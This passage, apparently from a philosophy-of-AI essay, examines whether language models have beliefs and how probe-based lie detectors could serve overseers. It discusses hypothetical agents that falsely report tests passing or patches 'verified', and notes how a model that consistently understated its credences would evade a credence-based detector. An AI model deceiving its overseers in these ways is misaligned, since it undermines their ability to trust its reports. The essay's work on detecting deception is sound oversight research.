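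Coherence requires a probe's readings to be consistent with one another. A model that accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" should also accept "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the same probe should work on compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence even where nobody knows the answer. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model shouldn't accept both claims. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that being true in some other possible world is just as coherent as actually being true, so a probe that tracked what is true in a carefully plotted novel would pass the test.

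Uniformity requires one way of reading the state to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the qualities of job candidates. The evidence is mixed, since Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions even for ordinary and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for the interpreter's benefit. A model that tracked the truth in a hundred separate ways would have beliefs in some sense, but no single probe would detect them all. If researchers later learned where to look for each kind of belief, the model could meet the standard without changing.

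The standard of use resembles Harding's condition of the same name. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella rather than a newspaper for keeping dry in the rain. If pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend the newspaper, the state probably guides its advice as a belief would. In other cases, it's often harder to say what the right effect would be. Honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs, but they use them to say different things.

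*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief as a representation that guides the answer, whether or not the model holds it true. The researchers told models, for example, that according to an encyclopedia the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. To measure how strongly "Paris" and "New York" were present, they fed activations from the model's reasoning back into it and checked which name appeared in the text it produced. The balance between the two predicted the final answer, and amplifying one steered the answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of attempts. Because this definition makes use the only standard, the model counts as believing both that the capital is Paris and that it is New York. Some of the prompts also told the model to treat the user's word as authoritative,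 so an answer of "New York" might show obedience rather than belief.

Even a state that meets all four standards may not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, suggest that it could be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. For example, a defence lawyer may plan a trial as if the client were innocent without believing it. Like beliefs, acceptances guide action, fit together fairly well and can concern any subject. But they vary with what is at stake, whereas beliefs should change only in response to evidence. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the stakes and watch what the system does, which they don't do when they fit a probe to true and false sentences.

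### Whether accuracy brings the world in

Although Herrmann and Levinstein set reference aside, their accuracy standard requires labels, which record facts about the world. They also connect this standard to the principle of charity. Donald Davidson held that we can't make sense of people unless we start by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. An interpreter of an unknown language starts with remarks about the rain or the chairs in the room before trying to interpret remarks about abstract subjects such as monetary policy.

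Charity of this kind makes content depend on surroundings. If a speaker on Twin Earth utters some sentence whenever XYZ falls from the sky, an interpreter who wants the speaker to be right must take the sentence to be about XYZ, and can do this only by seeing what is falling. A researcher who scores a probe has already decided to read the test sentences as English, so the labels test how belief-like the state is under that reading but do little to show that the reading is correct.

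The principle of charity can rule out some mistaken interpretations. If we interpret the model's state for "Paris" as being about Rome and change nothing else, the model's acceptance of "Paris is in France" becomes an error, as does much else it accepts about Paris, so charity rules that interpretation out. But if the interpretations of the names and relations all shift together, as in Putnam's relabelling, every sentence keeps its true or false label, and charity gives no reason to prefer either reading.

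The accuracy standard might also imply that a model trained entirely on false documents has no beliefs, though it may simply have false ones. David Lewis's version of charity handles this case better. He would attribute to a subject the errors that we would have made with the same evidence and training, so a model trained only on documents giving 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes would believe that figure. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs explain success, but they allow that reasonableness may suit models trained on curated or synthetic text. Their standard also applies only to questions where we expect the model to have knowledge, so a model can meet it and still have some false beliefs.

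### Beliefs as the best explanation of behavior

Davidson and Lewis both contributed to interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire together. To desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. A model could therefore have internal states with content but no beliefs, if its behavior were too disorganized for any set of beliefs and desires to explain.

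Interpretationists disagree about what evidence the interpreter can use. Davidson allowed only behavior, and Daniel Dennett continued in that tradition with the "intentional stance", in which we predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. Lewis gave the interpreter every physical fact about a person called Karl and asked how to get from those facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Chalmers describes a version for AI that starts from a system's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about its environment.

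Those last facts matter even if only behavior counts. Imagine that a hospital and a bank have bought the same program, and each uses the same kind of coding agent to repair its copy. The two agents receive identical instructions and type identical commands, but one repairs the hospital's copy and the other repairs the bank's. To explain why the hospital's copy now works, we would say that the hospital's agent believed there was a fault in that copy. An interpreter who knew only what happened inside the agents and what they typed would have to give both the same beliefs. So interpretationism still faces the externalist's problem, but it can naturally take the missing facts into account, because an action usually affects something outside the agent.

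Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to language models. A slight change in the wording of a question can change what a model does, which makes it hard to find one set of beliefs behind its behavior. They consider two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs. The second is that there may be one stable agent that has a goal something like pleasing its users and often says things it doesn't believe, in which case the instability is evidence of lying.

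### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how far a single degree of belief explains a model's answers. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's record and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who has a secret role, and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average.

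Each case came with 16 questions. One asked for a probability, two for a rating on a five-step scale and 13 for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of the decisions presented the same stakes in three ways. A model might have to decide, for instance, whether to

- act if the probability is above 20%
- act when missing a real case costs four times as much as a false alarm
- take a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one if not.

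Anyone who maximizes expected value should answer all three the same way, because the bet gains on average when 4p > 1 − p, or p > 20%.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β·logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)), also called the log-odds. The ratio of α to β determines how high z must be before "yes" becomes more likely than "no", and β determines how sharply the answer changes there. With invented values, two models with the same threshold of 0.25 can behave quite differently:

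| Degree of belief z | Chance of "yes" if α = 2.2 and β = 2 | Chance of "yes" if α = 0.55 and β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 63% |

To test the assumption, they withheld either the decisions or the three probability judgments, inferred z from the remaining answers, and used it to predict the withheld ones. For highly capable models such as GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. The predictions were much worse for small models such as Gemma 3 4B. Inferring two numbers for each case instead of one brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

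Weaker models' answers also depended on how a question presented the stakes, and their threshold for acting was often a higher z when the choice was a bet. In the strongest models this effect largely disappeared, and their thresholds were close to those in their instructions. These results partly meet the test that Friedman and Duede ask for. When the stakes changed, the threshold moved but the same z still predicted the answers, as expected of belief but not of acceptance. However, the stakes were only words in a prompt, and Friedman and Duede want tests in many realistic settings.

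The study provides good evidence about attitude but almost none about content. If two patients had identical records, a model would have the same z for both, and only the surroundings would determine which patient each judgment was about.

### Keeping a log of attitudes

Many people deny that language models have minds, and therefore that they have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by proposing generalized attitudes, which don't require a mind. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. He similarly speaks of "quasi-beliefs" in a later paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) replies that philosophers must eventually determine whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. Congdon's point is fair as philosophy, but an overseer who wants to predict what a model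 will do can leave the question for later.

The thought log that Chalmers proposes would record these attitudes over time. In the sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and then makes it. A truth probe gives a reading only for a sentence that someone has chosen, so producing a log would also require a way to find the propositions. The log couldn't list them all, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the active or most important attitudes.

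Lewis had already suggested a format for such entries. Each would state that Karl believes or desires something to a certain degree at a certain time, and would identify what he believes or desires by a sentence, the context, and whether the language is ours or Karl's. An externalist would use the context and the language to record what is missing from the activations.

Marcus Ashby questions whether there is a unique log to find. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, Ashby's poster for a 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, revives an argument that W. V. Quine began and Davidson developed. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may explain everything a system does equally well, even if we assume the system is ideally rational. What appears in the log would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices. Ashby concludes that we must either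 give up interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one set.

In Smolin and Wilder's formula, for example, adding 1.1 to logit(z) in every case and subtracting 1.1β from α leaves the predicted decisions unchanged. Before the change, the model in the table's middle column is at its threshold for acting when it assigns disease a probability of 25%. After the change, it is at its threshold in the same case, but both the probability it assigns and the threshold are now 50%. The decisions alone can't show whether the model gives more weight to avoiding a missed diagnosis or assigns disease a higher probability.

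Smolin and Wilder settle the matter by assuming that z equals, on average, the probability the model states. This assumption is reasonable for predicting answers but risky for catching lies, because if a model understated its log-odds by the same amount every time, the method would take the understated figure as its belief. The decisions with explicit stakes offer a check, since a model that followed the instructions about stakes but distorted its reports would seem to use the wrong threshold. The check would miss a model that also distorted its decisions to match its reports.

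This indeterminacy matters more to an overseer than Putnam's relabelling does, because relabelling never changes whether a model accepts a sentence. Attributing different beliefs to the model, with different desires to compensate, can change that, and with it whether the model's statement was honest.

### Whose belief it is

A lie requires that whoever makes the statement also holds it false, so a lie detector needs some view about who that is. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss the main candidates:

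| Candidate | What it is | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and architecture | Behaves very differently from one conversation to the next |
| Hardware | The chips that run the model | One conversation can move between data centers, and one chip can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | Ends if the service switches to another model partway through |
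| Thread | The whole conversation, whichever models produce it | Can join quite different models into one believer |
| Persona in one conversation | The stretch in which one character is active | A single conversation may contain several believers |
| Persona across conversations | The mechanisms in a model that produce that character | Its conversations don't share what they learn |

Chalmers favors the thread. Beckmann and Butlin consider the virtual instance and the two kinds of persona the strongest candidates. They show that a persona persists through a conversation in the stored activations as well as the text. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being. When they asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored activations for its earlier replies by about 15% towards its usual assistant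 character, without changing the text, and it called itself a language model every time.

Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs about a particular case also depend on the conversation. They had two models reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers. So a model's belief about whether a certain player is the werewolf depends heavily on the individual run, while its knowledge of what werewolves are comes from the weights that every run shares.

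If externalists are right, the content of such a belief also has two origins. "Werewolf" gets its meaning from the history of the word or of the model's training, and "this player" gets its reference from the game in the prompt. The virtual instance includes both the trained weights and the conversation, so it is the most convenient choice of believer for an overseer. Role-play doesn't necessarily change the believer, even on a persona-based view. Beckmann and Butlin treat Darwin as a role, a shallower pattern of behavior that a model can take on without changing persona. When a model speaking as Darwin asserts that aether transmits light, a low probe reading conflicts with the statement on either view. The model still isn't lying, because the user asked for the performance. The two views differ when the persona changes. If a model denies being conscious and later claims to be, in a character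 like the one Qwen adopted, the virtual instance has contradicted itself, but on a persona-based view two believers disagree.

### What a lie detector has to compare

Smolin and Wilder point out that tests of lying, such as the 2025 benchmark MASK, assume that a model has beliefs against which its statements can count as lies. A probe-based detector checks whether the model internally rejects a sentence it has asserted. A mismatch isn't always a lie. A thermostat that displays 70 degrees while its sensor registers 60 is faulty, not dishonest. But a mismatch is a good reason to investigate, as long as the statement and the internal state have the same content.

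In many cases we can be confident that a statement and an internal state share the same content without knowing exactly what that content is. Suppose the coding agents in the hospital and the bank both write "All the tests passed", and a probe gives that sentence a low reading in each. In each place, the statement and the state are both about the local tests. Let S(e) be what the statement says in surroundings e, and B(e) what the state rejects there. The detector requires S(e) = B(e) in the actual surroundings, but we don't need to know what e is to use it.

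This works because the statement and the state both get their content from the tests the agent has just run. If the model's states have no content about the world, the state isn't about the tests, and strictly speaking the two don't contradict each other. The detector would still have found that the agent wrote a sentence it internally marks as false, which is reason enough to run the tests again.

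Content is harder to hold fixed when two communities use a word differently. Imagine a company whose engineers call a patch "verified" only after a person has reviewed it. The company's coding agents learned the word mainly from one another's logs, where it usually describes patches that have passed an automatic check. An agent writes to an engineer, "The patch is verified." The patch has passed the check, but nobody has reviewed it. The probe gives the sentence a high reading, so the detector reports no mismatch.

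| Sense of "verified" in the agent's state | What the agent believes | Its statement to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers' | Falsely, that a person has reviewed the patch | An honest mistake |
| The agents' | Truly, that the patch passed the check | A misunderstanding, or a deliberate attempt to mislead |

The applicable row depends on whether the agent defers to the engineers, as Burge's patient defers to doctors, or belongs to the agents' own community. The activation for "The patch is verified" could be the same in both cases. Here S(e) comes from the engineers' language, but B(e) may come from the agents' language, so a match between the sentence and the reading doesn't show that the agent told the engineer what it believes.

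The engineer can avoid much of this problem by probing a different sentence, "A person has reviewed the patch." The engineer would learn from a low reading that the patch needs a review, but not what the agent means by "verified", since Burge's patient could also have denied that his thigh is a joint while insisting that he had arthritis there. If that reading is low, a high reading for "The engineer thinks a person has reviewed the patch" would be evidence of deceit. Both tests depend on someone first suspecting that the agent uses "verified" in an unusual way.
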